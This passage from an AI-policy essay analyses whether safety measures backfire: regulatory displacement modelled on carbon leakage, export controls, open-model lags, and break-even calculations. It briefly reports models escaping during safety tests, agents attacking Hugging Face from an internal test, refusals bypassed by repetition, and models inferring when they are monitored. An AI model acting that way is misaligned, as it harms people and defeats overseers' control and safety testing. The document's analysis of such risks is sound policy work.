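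Warnings also have benefits that the experiments do not measure, since developers and governments are unlikely to prepare for dangers nobody has described. Developers can counter the possible harm by changing their training data, which seems to have far fewer drawbacks than asking researchers to stay silent. The case for leaving text out of the training data is stronger when the text would help a model avoid detection. Tice and colleagues give the example of detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, which could help the model infer when someone is watching.

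## Does regulation shift development to less careful developers?

A government can make every developer under its authority take precautions that only the careful ones take voluntarily. Developers elsewhere can carry on as before, and if the rule is expensive, they may also gain customers, investors and staff. Critics of AI regulation argue that the world could then be in more danger than it would be without the rule. Their argument has five premises:

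- the rule binds only some developers;
- it slows their work or drives it elsewhere;
- other developers take up the work;
- those developers are less careful;
- the added risk is larger than the risk the rule removes.

The first premise holds for almost any rule that one country makes alone. The rest of the argument depends heavily on the displacement rate, the share of regulated development that moves to developers the rule doesn't cover. Nobody has measured this rate for AI, but economists have studied a similar problem in climate policy.

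### Carbon leakage

If one country makes it expensive to emit carbon dioxide, its steelmakers may lose business to steelmakers abroad, whose emissions then rise. Economists call this carbon leakage. The leakage rate is the rise in emissions abroad divided by the fall at home, so a policy that cuts 100 tonnes at home and adds 25 tonnes abroad has a leakage rate of 25%. A policy with a leakage rate above 100% raises total world emissions.

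*Revisiting Carbon Leakage* (Misch and Wingender, 2021) used the effects of energy prices on emissions and trade to estimate leakage in 38 countries. The average rate was 25%. It was 7% for the United States and 14% for China, but more than 40% for Luxembourg and Norway, since leakage tends to be higher in small economies that trade a lot.

Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola (2026), in *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, reviewed research on schemes that make companies hold permits for their emissions. In 25 modelling studies, estimated leakage rates averaged 27% and ranged from −8% to 90%. The rate can be negative because cleaner technology may spread abroad. Studies of companies' actual behaviour found no significant effect on international trade, perhaps because European regulators had given vulnerable industries generous free permits. But companies did shift investment to places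 without such schemes, even under China's pilot schemes, where emitting a tonne cost about $5 on average. A rule may therefore affect where companies build next more than what their existing plants do.

Most of these estimates are far below 100%, so climate policies usually reduce emissions despite leakage. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from, but a careless AI developer may create much more risk than a careful one doing the same amount of work. An AI rule could therefore increase overall risk even if it shifted only a small share of the work to less careful developers.

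### The break-even displacement rate

Call the total risk from the regulated developers' work 1 before the rule. The rule cuts the risk of each unit of work that stays by a fraction f. A share d of the work moves to outside developers, who are k times as risky per unit as the regulated developers were before the rule. The risk is now

(1 − d) × (1 − f) + d × k

The rule lowers the total risk if this is less than 1, which means that

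d < f / (k − 1 + f)

If the rule cuts the risk per unit by 30% and outside developers are twice as risky, the break-even displacement rate is 0.3 / 1.3, or 23%. If they are four times as risky, it is 0.3 / 3.3, or 9%. The table gives the break-even rate for other values. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured f or k.

| Cut in risk per unit (f) | k = 1.5 | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 10 |
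|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 9% | 3% | 1% |
| 30% | 38% | 23% | 9% | 3% |
| 60% | 55% | 38% | 17% | 6% |

A leakage rate from climate research can't be used directly in this table, because it compares changes in emissions, while the displacement rate is a share of activity. Suppose a rule with f at 30% displaces 10% of development to developers who are twice as risky (k = 2). If total risk before the rule is 1, the risk at home falls by 0.37 and the risk abroad rises by 0.2, so the leakage rate is 54% and total risk falls by 17%. If outside developers are four times as risky, the risk abroad rises by 0.4, so the leakage rate is 108% and the rule increases total risk. For the same rule with k at 2, a leakage rate of 25%, the average for carbon, corresponds to a displacement rate of only about 4%.

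The most important assumption is that all the work that leaves reappears somewhere else. In practice, some of it would probably never happen. If only half of it reappears and k is 4, the share that can leave before the rule backfires rises from 9% to 23%. If only a quarter reappears, the rule can't raise the risk at all, because the work that leaves is replaced by a quarter as much work at four times the risk, which adds up to the same risk as before. Total development could also grow if foreign governments took the rule as an opportunity to expand their own AI industries, and the share would then be below 9%.

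The formula also assumes that outside developers stay as careless as before. If they copy the precautions that a rule makes standard elsewhere, k falls, much as cleaner technology can reduce emissions abroad. The formula further assumes that risk is proportional to the amount of work, which would be badly wrong if only the leading developer mattered. A rule might then move very little work and still let a reckless company take the lead, or move a lot of work to companies too far behind to build anything dangerous.

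### The 2023 debate about a pause

People worry most about regulation shifting development to less careful developers when the proposed rule is a ban. In March 2023, an open letter asked AI companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Later that year, a group of people who all thought AI was dangerous debated whether to pause it. Scott Alexander summarised the debate in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* and noted that none of them defended the six-month pause itself. One objection was that the companies most worried about safety would be the most likely to obey, so a weakly enforced pause would mainly hold back the careful ones.

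The AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that a pause would probably backfire. She thought a worldwide pause very unlikely, because any country that stayed out could gain enormous wealth and military power. She therefore considered what would happen if only some Western countries paused, and predicted that:

- illegal laboratories in those countries would train models remotely on computers abroad;
- the researchers who cared least about safety would go to work for foreign companies, perhaps without leaving home;
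- other governments would promote AI research in the hope of leaping ahead;
- legal companies would exploit loopholes in the definition of a restricted model.

Belrose's first two predictions suggest a high k, since people who evade or flee a safety rule are likely to be less careful than the average developer. But she also assumed that AI would improve somewhat more slowly in the countries that did not pause. Total development would then fall, which counts in favour of the pause.

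In a complete pause, f is 100%, because halted work carries no risk while the pause lasts, so the break-even displacement rate is 1/k. If outside developers are four times as risky, a pause raises the risk only if more than a quarter of the halted work reappears abroad. Belrose may be right that this much would, but she lists ways for work to escape without showing how much of it would. She also argued that a pause would cause harm through an overhang, which would add to any harm from displacement.

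David Manheim, another participant, thought she was too pessimistic about international agreement. He cited treaties limiting nuclear weapons and the bans on human cloning and on CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. The two bans are weak precedents because countries gave up little. Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison. One participant took their spread as evidence that a pause was impossible. Manheim replied that more countries would have built them without international cooperation. He later conceded that a full moratorium on AI would be harder to achieve than he had argued.

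Matthew Barnett objected that a ban on AI, unlike most regulation, can't allow exceptions, because banning it in the United States achieves little if someone can train it in Switzerland. He compared the problem to tax havens, which survive because each profits from staying outside the common rule. He and Belrose also feared that enforcing a ban everywhere would require a global authority powerful enough to become a permanent tyranny. Alexander thought this worry silly, since global treaties usually fail because countries don't sign them or because the treaties don't work.

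Alexander's own answer to the displacement problem was to negotiate a treaty first and sign it only if enough other countries did. Under this plan, the claim that China would never agree is no reason to avoid talks, unless the talks create so much momentum that a government signs a bad deal. This is a good answer to the claim that seeking a pause means pausing alone, but it requires politicians to hold out for the right treaty.

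### Whether politicians would settle for less

In 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to halt the construction of data centres in the United States. Anton Leicht, in *Press Play To Continue*, argues that even people who care only about preventing catastrophe should oppose such a pause. If the United States pauses alone, he expects computing power, money and talent to eventually shift elsewhere, probably beyond the reach of democratic governments. Advocates of a pause acknowledge this problem and want a treaty to solve it, but Leicht thinks the political process would strip the treaty from their proposal.

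He reasons that a pause could become law only with support from people worried about jobs, the environment and the power of technology companies. These groups have larger constituencies than people worried about catastrophe, so they would win most disputes over the details. Their politicians would also want a success before the presidential primaries, and a treaty would take much longer. He thinks the likely result is a domestic ban and a promise to deal with the rest of the world later.

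Leicht also expects a backlash. Moderate Democrats condemned the bill within hours, and he thinks other politicians will denounce a pause as an easy way to show they are not against technology. More modest safety proposals could then lose support because people associate them with the pause. Supporters of radical demands often reply that such demands make moderate ones look reasonable. Leicht says this works only if some moderates share the radicals' aims, and he sees none who want a gentler version of the pause.

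That last claim looks weaker since Amodei called in September for limits on the rate of unchecked progress, a milder version of much the same idea. The bill may not have prompted his call, since he gave other reasons, but a moderate position now exists. Leicht's forecast about the treaty is harder to dismiss. Legislators could write a law that takes effect only when certain other countries adopt comparable limits. Leicht would expect them to drop that condition, and nobody can test his forecast until such a bill comes close to passing.

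Leicht's description of the AI industry also counts against rapid displacement. He stresses that AI development depends on huge data centres and an extremely complex supply chain, and that democracies control most of the critical parts. Developers elsewhere would need years to replace what the United States had stopped. The bill's supporters rely on this too, since the bill strictly limits chip exports. Leicht replies that supply chains can migrate and that many chips are already abroad. The two views are compatible, because displacement could be small in the first year of a pause and large in the tenth.

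### How easily frontier development moves

A developer that left the United States to escape a rule couldn't take its data centres along, and the American government could stop it from buying the chips it would still need. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips used to train leading models, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan with machines from the Dutch company ASML.

New data centres are easier to put elsewhere. In 2025, OpenAI announced plans for a very large one in Abu Dhabi. The attractions were money and electricity rather than weaker safety rules, but the plan shows a leading developer is willing to build far from home. This fits the evidence on carbon regulation, which is clearer for shifts in investment than for shifts in existing trade.

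People move even more easily. Manus, an AI agent company founded in China, moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in 2025, amid American restrictions on investment in Chinese AI. Manus builds products on top of other companies' models, so its move is weak evidence of how easily a company that trains the largest models could leave.

In a closer example, some Chinese developers have trained models in South-East Asian data centres to use American chips that they could not buy for use in China. They moved the training but kept most of the company at home, much as Belrose predicted for illegal laboratories. A burdensome rule can therefore push frontier development abroad, at least when another country has the chips and allows their use.

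### What export controls did

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. The purpose was mainly military, but the controls also affect how much work Chinese developers could take up if regulation elsewhere displaced it. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on about 2,000 H800 chips, which Nvidia had modified to comply with the first version of the rules. The United States restricted that chip too before V3 appeared. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that the company's main problem was access to chips, not money.

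The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model from January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ computing operations. Its speculative estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, is about 11 times as high. Yet Kimi K2.5 scored 148 and GPT-5 scored 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one measure. Chinese developers may have come close with far less computing power, partly because repeating an advance takes fewer resources than making it first.

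These figures support both sides. A shortage of chips limits how much extra work Chinese developers could do if American companies slowed down, but those developers need fewer chips than one might expect. Kimi K2.5's training computation would fall well below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in California's SB 53, and below the 10²⁵ at which European law presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. A rule that identifies dangerous models by training computation alone could therefore miss efficient developers even if it covered every country.

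Export controls gave Chinese companies a stronger reason to develop domestic chips, which would weaken later controls. The policy has also been unstable. In December 2025, President Trump said Nvidia could sell its more powerful H200 chip to approved customers in China.

### How far behind the outside developers are

Most measurements of the gap between Chinese and American models compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, with closed models, which customers can use only through the developer. This roughly compares the two countries, because the strongest open-weight models in 2026 have mostly been Chinese and nearly all the strongest closed ones have been American. The match is imperfect because American companies also release open-weight models and Chinese companies keep some models closed.

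In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January. That figure is rough, because the average gap of 8 points on Epoch AI's index is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* argues that the gap is almost twice as large as public benchmarks suggest, which would make it closer to eight months. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* had earlier estimated the gap at four to eight months.

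In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier at cyberattacks, down from six to ten months for models released in most of 2025. On short tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it. In a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as the older Claude Opus 4.5. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber lag at six to seven months for a newer model, GLM-5.3.

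AISI warned that its result did not show whether open-weight models would match the large gains that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. A later joint test by AISI and its American counterpart suggests that at least one, Kimi K3, has not. It beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models at exploiting software weaknesses, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The article suggests that distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs) may explain why.

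Alexander described a pause in which the leading country stops just before dangerous AI arrives and resumes shortly before others catch up. In his example, the West was two years ahead, so it could pause for almost two years. The gaps measured in 2026 would allow a pause of only a few months.

However, the lag doesn't show how quickly followers would advance alone. Developers who copy published methods or distil stronger models would probably slow down if the leaders stopped. Alexander wrote in 2023 that China had only copied American advances, and that its ability to do cutting-edge research was still unproven. DeepSeek's work on efficient training has since shown that Chinese companies can make important advances. Even so, followers who partly depend on the leaders can't take up all of the leaders' work, so the displacement rate is probably lower than a short lag suggests.

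### Whether the outside developers are less careful

The evidence on safeguards supports this premise for open-weight models. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but repeating the request a few times got past the refusals. Kimi K3 helped with offensive operations without refusing. Anyone can also remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, and the developer cannot monitor or withdraw copies. If a rule led customers to replace a closed model with an equally capable open-weight one, the risk of misuse would probably rise.

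This evidence is about misuse, though, and is less informative about whether a developer would lose control of its own systems. The most serious known escapes in 2026 happened during tests of American companies' models. Nationality also does not determine how careful a developer is, since all four models in the July test of safeguards were American and only two withstood it.

China also regulates its AI developers. Since August 2023, it has required companies that offer generative AI to the public to follow rules on training data and content. Services that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. Since September 2025, companies have had to label AI-generated content. But these rules mostly concern political content, social stability and consumer protection. The 2023 rules also exempt research and any system that isn't offered to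 the public in China, so they do little to control dangerous research inside a company.

Someone can worry about displacement to China without believing that Chinese developers are less careful. Zach Stein-Perlman told Alexander that he was mainly concerned about coordination, because he thought the leading developers could more easily agree to slow down near the end if they were few and all in the West. If so, displacement would do harm by making such an agreement harder, and a comparison of developers' safety practices might not reveal that harm.

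Nobody has a reliable estimate of k. It could be close to 1 if a rule shifts work to another well-run company, or very high if the work goes to people who left because they disliked safety rules. To show that a particular law backfires, a critic has to say who would take up the work.

### What current AI laws have moved

The European Union has regulated general-purpose AI models since August 2025. Its rules apply to any developer that offers a model there, wherever the model was trained. Developers of the most capable models must assess serious risks, report serious incidents and protect their models against theft. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report critical incidents and protect whistleblowers. New York's similar law, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027. Illinois has restricted some uses of AI, such as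 therapy and discriminatory hiring, but these restrictions give companies little reason to train models elsewhere.

No leading developer is known to have moved its training because of these laws. European rules have clearly delayed products, however. Google launched its Bard chatbot in most of the world in May 2023 but not in the European Union until July. Apple held back its AI features from European iPhones in 2024, blaming competition law, and Meta withheld some of its Llama models from Europe. The companies still trained their models in much the same places. A delayed launch could send customers to a less careful rival, but it does not by itself shift development.

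Europe is a weak test of whether regulation drives developers away, since few frontier developers were there to begin with. California is a better test because OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters there. Both have stayed, but the state's AI law gives them little reason to leave. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and the duties apply to the developer rather than the data centre. Much of the training already happens in other states, such as Texas and Tennessee.

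A light rule like this probably displaces very little development, but it may not cut the risk by much either. If it lowers the risk per unit by 1% and outside developers are four times as risky, the break-even displacement rate is only 0.3%. Displacement seems likely to stay below even that rate when a company can comply by filing a few reports and getting some legal advice. The experience with SB 53 therefore gives no reason to think transparency laws backfire, but it doesn't show how developers would respond to a ban or to a licence that took a year to obtain.

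### Rules that are harder to escape

Regulators can limit displacement by regulating access to a market instead of the place where development happens. A developer then gains nothing by moving, because it faces the same rule wherever it trains. Climate policy has a similar device, the border carbon adjustment, which charges importers for the emissions from making their goods. *Would border carbon adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?* (Branger and Quirion, 2014) found that models predicted average leakage of 14% without such charges and 6% with them.

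There is some evidence that AI companies accept strict rules to keep a market. When Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI added privacy notices and age checks, and the service returned within about a month. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the European Union's voluntary code of practice, which helps developers show that they comply with its AI law. Meta refused to sign, though it still has to obey the law. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and no Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

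Restricting market access puts less pressure on developers who don't need the market. When the Italian authority questioned DeepSeek in January 2025, the company answered that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. Italy blocked the app, but anyone could still download the model. A rule that applies only when a company sells a model can also come too late. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from an internal test. To reduce that kind of risk, a government would have to make market access depend on how the company develops and tests its models before release.

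Rules on chips affect even developers who don't want to sell to the regulating country. They work best alongside a domestic rule, because they stop foreign developers from taking over the work that domestic companies give up. Experience with China suggests that such rules slow developers more than they stop them. The rules also become less effective as training becomes more efficient. If the computing power needed for a given level of ability halved every year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power could reach the leader's current level in a little more than three years. Developers can also get around the rules through smuggling, rented computers abroad and new suppliers.

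Agreements between states deal with displacement most directly, because they leave fewer places for the work to go. In the modelling studies of climate policy reviewed by Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, covering another 10% of the world's emissions was associated with about 4.7 percentage points less leakage, the shift of emissions to places the policy doesn't cover. One study they describe estimated that leakage from European climate policy through lost competitiveness would fall from 28% to 3% if China joined.

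Leicht is less hopeful about partial agreements on AI, since a single country that stayed out could become the new centre of development. Barnett's comparison with tax havens supports the same conclusion. But a tax haven needs little more than favourable laws, whereas a haven for frontier AI needs chips, electricity and skilled people. If the countries that control the chip supply joined the agreement, then for some years a country outside it could take up only a small part of the displaced work. An agreement that left out the United States, China or the main chip-making countries would be much easier to escape.

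Leicht prefers to start with rules that give developers little reason to leave. He wants governments to require transparency and protect whistleblowers, then build a market for independent safety assessments, and restrict development only where those assessments find problems that companies won't fix. This sequence keeps displacement low while governments learn which stricter rules are worth having. But it may take years, and someone who expects dangerous systems sooner could reasonably accept more displacement in return for a larger cut in risk.

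## Break-even calculations when a measure may backfire

The acceptable chance of backfire depends on how likely a catastrophe is, how much the measure could help and what it costs. Economists often combine these into a break-even probability, the lowest probability of catastrophe at which a measure's expected benefit equals its cost. Several well-known calculations leave out the chance that the measure raises the risk. Including it can raise the break-even probability slightly or many times over, or mean that no such probability exists.

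### The usual rule

Let p be the probability of catastrophe without the measure, L the loss if a catastrophe happens and C the cost of the measure. If the measure is certain to cut the risk by a fraction g, it prevents an expected loss of p × g × L. It is worth its cost when

p > C / (gL)

Suppose a measure costs $1 billion and cuts the risk of catastrophe, p, by a thousandth of its value, for example from 10% to 9.99%. If the loss is $1 quadrillion (10¹⁵ dollars), the measure is worth buying at any p above 0.1%. A loss of that size is a reasonable assumption. The podcast episode *Carl Shulman on the common-sense case for existential risk work* puts the loss from the death of all Americans at $1.3 quadrillion, based on the $4 million that US government agencies will spend to save one life.

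Low thresholds like this one make spending look easy to justify. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies far more spending on catastrophic risk, even if future generations count for nothing. They add that their risk estimates needn't be very accurate, because the spending is often justified as long as the risk exceeds some low value.

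The economist Charles Jones reaches a similar conclusion with a model of the whole economy in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). If the risk of extinction is 1% and spending could remove half of it, the best policy in his model is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. He also ran 10 million simulations with different inputs. In about a third of them, the best policy was to spend nothing, because the risk was too small or the spending too ineffective. Spending never raised the risk in any simulation, because Jones drew its effectiveness from a range between 0% and 99%.

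*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by Growiec and Prettner, makes an even more optimistic assumption about what money can do. It compares risky AI with a world in which people give up part of their consumption every year and the risk disappears completely. Under this assumption, society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption even if the probability of doom is about 1%.

### Adding the chance of backfire

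The calculation can include backfire with four more quantities. Let a be the chance that the measure has any effect on the risk, and q the chance that such an effect is good. A good effect lowers the risk by a net fraction g, from p to p(1 − g), and a bad effect raises it by a net fraction h, from p to p(1 + h).

The expected fall in risk, as a fraction of p, is the measure's expected efficacy:

a[qg − (1 − q)h]

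This takes the place of g in the usual rule, so the measure is worth its cost when

p > C / (L × a[qg − (1 − q)h])

In the table, C is $1 billion, L is $1 quadrillion, g is 1% and a is 10%. All of these values are illustrative.

| Chance that an effect is good (q) | Rise in risk if it is bad (h) | Expected efficacy | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | not applicable | 0.1% | 0.10% |
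| 70% | 0 | 0.07% | 0.14% |
| 70% | 0.3% (0.3g) | 0.061% | 0.16% |
| 70% | 1% (equal to g) | 0.04% | 0.25% |
| 55% | 1% (equal to g) | 0.01% | 1% |
| 50% | 1% (equal to g) | 0 | none |

A modest chance of backfire makes little difference here. Someone who puts p at 5% would buy the measure in any of the first five rows. The break-even probability rises steeply only when the good and bad effects nearly cancel out. If h equals g, the break-even probability is 5% when q is 51% and 50% when q is 50.1%. Karnofsky remarked that the odds of helping are worse than 51 to 49. He was talking about effects on the far future, but such odds would greatly weaken the case for a measure like this.

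Expected efficacy is positive only if

q > h / (g + h)

If a backfire would do as much harm as a success would do good, q has to be above 50%. If it would do 0.3 times as much harm, q has to be above about 23%, and if it would do three times as much, q has to be above 75%. For capability externalities, Christiano's A × B × C could be used to estimate h relative to g, though in his model the harm accompanies the benefit instead of replacing it.

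Below the required q, no probability of catastrophe justifies the measure, and a higher probability makes it worse. The usual argument that AI is too dangerous for us to do nothing therefore counts against the measure. Suppose h equals g and q is 40%, so that expected efficacy is −0.02%. The measure then adds $2 billion to the expected loss at a p of 1% and $20 billion at a p of 10%, on top of its cost of $1 billion.

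The condition on q doesn't include C, L, a or p, so a measure that fails it would not be worth adopting even if it were free. Placing a higher value on future generations wouldn't change this, because a larger L also increases the expected harm. Shulman and Thornley's point that the risk only has to exceed some low value is correct for measures with positive expected efficacy. Better estimates of the risk would not help to justify other measures.

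Very pessimistic people are a partial exception. A probability can't go above 100%, so if p is already 90%, a backfire can raise it by at most a ninth. A measure that would halve the risk if it worked then needs only an 18% chance of working to break even, even if every backfire made catastrophe certain. Very pessimistic people can therefore reasonably accept gambles that would be reckless at a p of 5%. But people often have a high p because they think alignment is very hard, in which case they may also have to assume a smaller g.

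The possibility of backfire can greatly reduce the best level of safety spending in Jones's model. Suppose spending has a 70% chance of working as he assumes and a 30% chance of raising the risk by as much as it would otherwise have lowered it. The expected reduction is then 40% of his figure, which is equivalent to lowering the share of the risk that spending can remove from 50% to 20%. Jones calculates that this change lowers the best level of spending from 15.8% of GDP to 5.9%. If the chance that spending works is below about 62%, the best level in his model is zero, because even the first dollar costs more than its expected benefit.

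### A backfire that adds a fixed amount of risk

So far, a backfire has raised the risk by a fraction of p. Some backfires would instead add about the same amount of risk however dangerous AI was to begin with. Call this amount H. The measure is now worth its cost when

a[qgp − (1 − q)H] × L > C

Even a free measure needs a minimum probability of catastrophe:

p > (1 − q)H / (qg)

Suppose a measure has a 70% chance of working, which would cut the risk of catastrophe by a tenth, and a 30% chance of backfiring, which would add 0.1 percentage points to the risk. The measure lowers the risk on average only if the initial risk is above about 0.43%. If the initial risk is 0.1%, success would lower it by only 0.01 points, so the measure would be harmful on average. If the initial risk is 10%, success would lower it by 1 point, and the measure is clearly a good bet.

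Price hardly affects the result in this example. If the measure costs $1 billion and has a 10% chance of having any effect, the break-even probability rises from 0.43% to 0.44%. Without the risk of backfire, it would be about 0.014%. The price of a measure can be a very small part of what is at stake, though supporters of cheap measures sometimes argue that they are worth trying because they cost so little.

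If the harm from backfire is proportional to p, two people who agree on q, g and h must also agree on whether a free measure lowers the risk, even if one puts p at 0.1% and the other at 50%. If the harm is fixed, the one who puts p at 0.1% may have good reason to oppose a measure that the other has good reason to support. People who think AI catastrophe very unlikely should therefore worry most about fixed harms.

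### Which routes fit which form

Most ways safety measures could backfire are closer to the proportional form. Speeding up capabilities does harm by reducing the time to prepare, which matters little if AI would have been safe anyway. In the earlier illustration, losing 16 weeks added about 0.15 percentage points to a risk of 10%, which makes h about 1.5%. Extra investment works similarly. A closer race leads companies to take less care, which also does more harm the more dangerous the technology is. Displacement is proportional too, because the formula for the break-even displacement rate multiplies the risk of each unit of work that moves.

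Some harms would be possible even if AI systems were easy to control. An attempt to enforce a worldwide ban could start a war between nuclear powers, or create the permanent tyranny that Barnett and Belrose feared. Confining powerful AI to a few projects could help a small group seize power. The chance of these outcomes depends mostly on governments and on the people running the projects, so a fixed H describes them better.

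Safety research that persuades a company to release a system also fits the fixed form, because the company's limit on acceptable risk determines how much risk the release can add. In the earlier example of the dangerous valley, the company released a system with a 5% risk that it would otherwise have withheld, so H is 5 points. With q at 70% and g at 10% as before, the research is a good bet only if p is above 21%.

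Escapes during safety tests fall somewhere between the two forms. A model that is likely to cause a catastrophe after release is probably also more dangerous if it escapes during a test, so the harm is partly proportional. But weak containment can also let a fairly ordinary model do damage.

A measure may be able to backfire in both ways. If a bad effect raises the risk by hp + H, a free measure is worthwhile when

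p > (1 − q)H / [qg − (1 − q)h]

provided that the bottom of the fraction is positive. With h equal to g and the other values from the first example of a fixed harm, the break-even probability rises from 0.43% to 0.75%.

### Rethink Priorities' model

In 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities released the cross-cause cost-effectiveness model, which accounts for projects that backfire. It compares projects in global health, animal welfare and existential risk reduction. Users enter a range of values for each input, such as the yearly risk of extinction, and the program draws 150,000 random combinations from those ranges.

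For an existential risk project, each combination describes one possible world. The program randomly sets whether the project has an effect, whether that effect is good or bad, and whether a catastrophe happens. In most worlds the project changes nothing. In a few it prevents an extinction, and in fewer still it causes one. The program then counts the years of human life gained or lost.

The tool comes with placeholder values for a very large AI alignment project costing at least $8 billion. The project has a 97.3% chance of having no effect. If it does have an effect, there is a 70% chance that the effect is good and a 30% chance that it is bad, and a bad effect is 30% as large as a good one. In the notation above, a is 2.7%, q is 70% and h is 0.3g, so expected efficacy is

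0.027 × (0.7g − 0.3 × 0.3g) = 0.027 × 0.61g

Backfire reduces the project's expected efficacy from 0.027 × 0.7g to 0.027 × 0.61g. The break-even probability is inversely proportional to expected efficacy, so it rises by about 15% (0.7 / 0.61). For example, if the project cost $10 billion, g were 10% and the loss were $1 quadrillion, the break-even probability would rise from 0.53% to 0.61%. The high chance of having no effect matters far more than backfire, because it makes the break-even probability 37 times what it would be if the project always had an effect.

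Some users thought that a project this large must be more likely to have some effect. A member of the team replied that alignment might be too hard to solve with any amount of money, or easy enough to solve without the project, and that companies and governments might not adopt a solution. He also thought it plausible that *a* should be somewhat higher and *q* lower, because a few billion dollars "is likely to shake things up", for better or worse. This change could easily favour the project. With *a* at 10% and *q* at 60%, expected efficacy would be almost three times as high as with the placeholder values, because a backfire would still do only 30% as much harm as a success does good.

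That low ratio deserves more doubt than the model allows for. Users can't give good and bad effects differently shaped ranges, so they can't easily represent a backfire that is usually mild but occasionally terrible. The team agreed that separate settings would be more realistic but wanted to keep the tool simpler. Suppose 95% of backfires do 0.1 times as much harm as a success does good, and the other 5% do 20 times as much. The formula uses the average harm, which is then about 1.1g instead of 0.3g. With q at 70%, the break-even probability would be 88% higher than with no harm from backfire, compared with 15% higher for the placeholder values.

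### Why the estimates changed sign

When Rethink Priorities allowed for a long future, its estimates for existential risk projects swung between positive and negative from one run of 150,000 samples to the next. The inputs were the same each time, and the estimates stabilized once the team included billions of samples, so the swings are not evidence that the projects are about as likely to do harm as good.

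The swings came from a few extreme worlds. A project with a 1 in 100,000 chance of determining whether humanity survives will do so in only one or two of 150,000 worlds. The value of those worlds varies enormously, because the model lets humanity spread through space and a 1% difference in growth rate becomes huge over 50,000 years. A single world can therefore determine whether the average is positive or negative. A team member explained that if a project backfires in a quarter of cases, one might expect about a quarter of the runs to give a negative average.

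One commenter suggested calculating the project's effect on the risk separately from the value of the future, then multiplying the two, as the break-even formula does. With the placeholder values, expected efficacy is 0.027 × 0.61g, which is positive however long the future is. The negative estimates for such a project would then come from using too few samples and would be no reason to reject it. But they do show how little anyone can predict about the actual result of a single project. That is a good reason for some people to care about risk aversion, which the formula leaves out.

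### When backfire and the size of the future go together

Multiplying expected efficacy by the value of the future gives the correct expected value only if the two are independent. The cross-cause model draws each input separately, so it assumes that they are. Rethink Priorities warned that if projects were more likely to backfire in worlds where humanity could colonise space quickly, their expected value "might turn out to be massively negative".

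Suppose there are two equally likely futures, one worth 1 unit and the other worth 1,000, and a backfire would do as much harm as a success would do good. If the probability of success, q, is 70% in both, the project is clearly worthwhile. Now suppose q is 95% in the less valuable future and 45% in the more valuable one. The average is still 70%, but the project is now harmful in expectation because it is more likely than not to backfire in the more valuable future. A model that used only the average q and the average value would wrongly show the project to be beneficial.

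With the placeholder values, the result reverses only if q in the large future is below 23%. That can't happen if the two futures are equally likely and q averages 70%, but it can if the large future is less likely. For example, if the large future has a 10% probability, q could be 20% in that future and about 76% in the other.

Rethink Priorities did not claim that such a correlation exists. It might exist because very powerful AI would speed up expansion into space and might also make safety work more likely to backfire, for instance because small gains in capabilities would matter more. But worlds with very powerful AI might also be the ones where good safety work matters most. Nobody seems to have studied the question enough to say which effect is larger. The problem is less serious for someone who values only the lives of people alive today, because L then varies much less across possible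 worlds.

### Guessing the inputs

All of these calculations depend on numbers that nobody has measured. Rethink Priorities had planned to supply authoritative default values, but its team could not agree on them, and one member advised users to put very little trust in the ones it published. Rethink Priorities' *Causes and uncertainty* says it is difficult to have much confidence in any particular estimate of the value of reducing existential risk. One could reasonably object that adding more guesses to a formula only makes the answer look more precise than it is.

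Simpler calculations have the same problem. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?*, a 2026 post by a first-year university student, assumes that each doubling of research effort lowers the risk by 5%, a figure the student admits to having made up. The post also used a 0.75% probability of AI catastrophe and attributed it to a group of forecasters whose actual estimate was 25%. This error changed the value of safety work by a factor of about 33, far more than backfire does with Rethink Priorities' values. But unlike an error in q or h, an error in p can't make a harmful measure look helpful when the harm is proportional.

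The post's calculation had no term for backfire, which one commenter called its biggest omission. The student then suggested a 90% chance that safety research lowers the risk and a 10% chance that it raises it by the same amount, which would make the break-even probability 25% higher than if the research were certain to help. The commenter was unsure about this approach and thought it more important that people entering the field be able to explain why past safety work did harm and how they would avoid doing the same. This is good advice, because such an explanation is also the best available basis for estimating q and h for a particular project.

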